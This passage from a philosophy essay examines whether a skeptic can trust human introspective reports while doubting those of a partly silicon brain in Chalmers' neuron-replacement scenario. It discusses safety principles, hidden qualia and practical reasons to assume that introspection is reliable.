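So undetected experience is worth taking seriously, and it counts against the idea that a healthy person would notice *every* large change in her experience. But it gives the skeptic little reason to doubt r0's report of bright red uniforms, because hidden qualia, like the words that Block thinks people may see without reporting, would be experiences people miss rather than ones they wrongly claim to have. Chalmers also restricts his principle to people who are paying attention, and Shiller thinks we probably can't attend to hidden qualia at all.

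r0 can't claim to know that he has no experiences beyond the ones he can find. Shiller compares this to looking at a grid of grey dots. Even if no dot has a particular shade, you aren't justified in believing so until you have looked through the grid. Introspection doesn't let you make a similar search for hidden qualia.

### How close is the possibility of error?

The skeptic can also say that r0 is much less likely to be wrong than ri. The skeptic may think that the same functional steps lead to true reports in a biological brain and false ones in a brain full of chips. Similarly, a watch set to London time will be wrong in New York, although its mechanism works equally well in both places. A traveller can distrust the watch after the flight without having to distrust it at home.

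Some philosophers express this idea with a safety principle, on which you know something only if you couldn't easily have believed it falsely. The skeptic takes seriously the possibility that silicon can't support experience, so she thinks ri could easily be wrong. r0 could be mistaken about a throbbing headache only if something were badly wrong with ordinary human introspection, which she considers a much more remote possibility.

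This gives her good reason to trust the earliest stages. A single chip can hardly make r1 badly wrong, even if it contributes nothing to experience. A serious mistake becomes a less remote possibility as more neurons are replaced. If experience would be half gone by r50 were silicon unable to support it, then r50 is badly wrong unless silicon can support experience, which the skeptic is unsure about. She can therefore trust patients until substantial fading might have occurred, but Chalmers needs her to trust them after that point.

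Macpherson finds the safety principle unsatisfying as an account of how we know our own minds. It implies that we have knowledge if error is remote, but it doesn't establish that error is remote. She also thinks she could know that she was conscious even if she were the only conscious person on an Earth full of zombies, where most people who checked whether they were conscious would reach the wrong answer.

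Shiller adds that accidental reliability doesn't justify a belief. In a world where every hen has forty-eight speckles, someone who always judged that a hen looked forty-eight-speckled would always be right, even if her judgment had nothing to do with the number of speckles. Humans might be right about their experience in the same accidental way.

These objections would matter if the skeptic had to prove that r0 is conscious, but she only has to explain why she trusts r0 more than ri, and the difference in risk explains that. Her explanation is stronger if she can add, with Block, that r0's experiences help cause his reports, because r0 would then not be right by accident.

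### Assuming reliability for the sake of research

None of this is independent evidence that people are right about their experience. Such evidence is hard to get because, as Vacchablogga points out, we mostly learn what people experience from what they tell us. If Dave says he is experiencing red, we can't check his report by assuming he is right. We can see whether his reports are consistent, or whether he winces while claiming to feel nothing unpleasant, but this is weak evidence.

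The reader who wondered whether we are all rn suggested that natural selection might help, since it produced r0. But natural selection can't favour a creature that judges its experience correctly over a functional duplicate that judges wrongly, because the two would survive and reproduce equally well. Vacchablogga also considers whether nearly all materials support consciousness, in which case humans would be very unlucky to be made of one that doesn't. Nobody knows how to find out what proportion do, and if it were 99 percent, silicon would probably be among them, so the skeptic would have little reason to doubt rn.

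The blogger therefore suggests a practical reason to accept the broad principle, which covers healthy, rational beings, whatever they are made of. We can't develop a theory of consciousness without assuming that we know something about our own experience. If rejecting the broad principle would commit us to doubting our own experience, we may as well accept the principle while doing research.

But most of this research doesn't need the broad principle. A psychologist who asks volunteers what they see needs ordinary humans to be roughly right, and the narrow principle, which covers only beings made of human material, is enough for that. The practical argument supports the broad principle only if a skeptic who doubts rn can't keep trusting r0, and Block's account of experience as a cause allows her to.

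Even if researchers did need the broad principle, that wouldn't make it true. Vacchablogga compares this to developing a drug based on an assumption about how it works. You have no evidence for the assumption, but the project is hopeless without it, and if the assumption is true, the drug is also safe. It may be sensible to continue the project, but it wouldn't be sensible to take the drug until someone has tested it.

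The blogger draws the same conclusion about uploading our minds to computers and deciding how to treat advanced AI systems. It applies equally to someone considering Schneider's surgery. That person may assume introspection is reliable when reading a psychology paper, but the assumption gives them no evidence that they would still be conscious after the operation.
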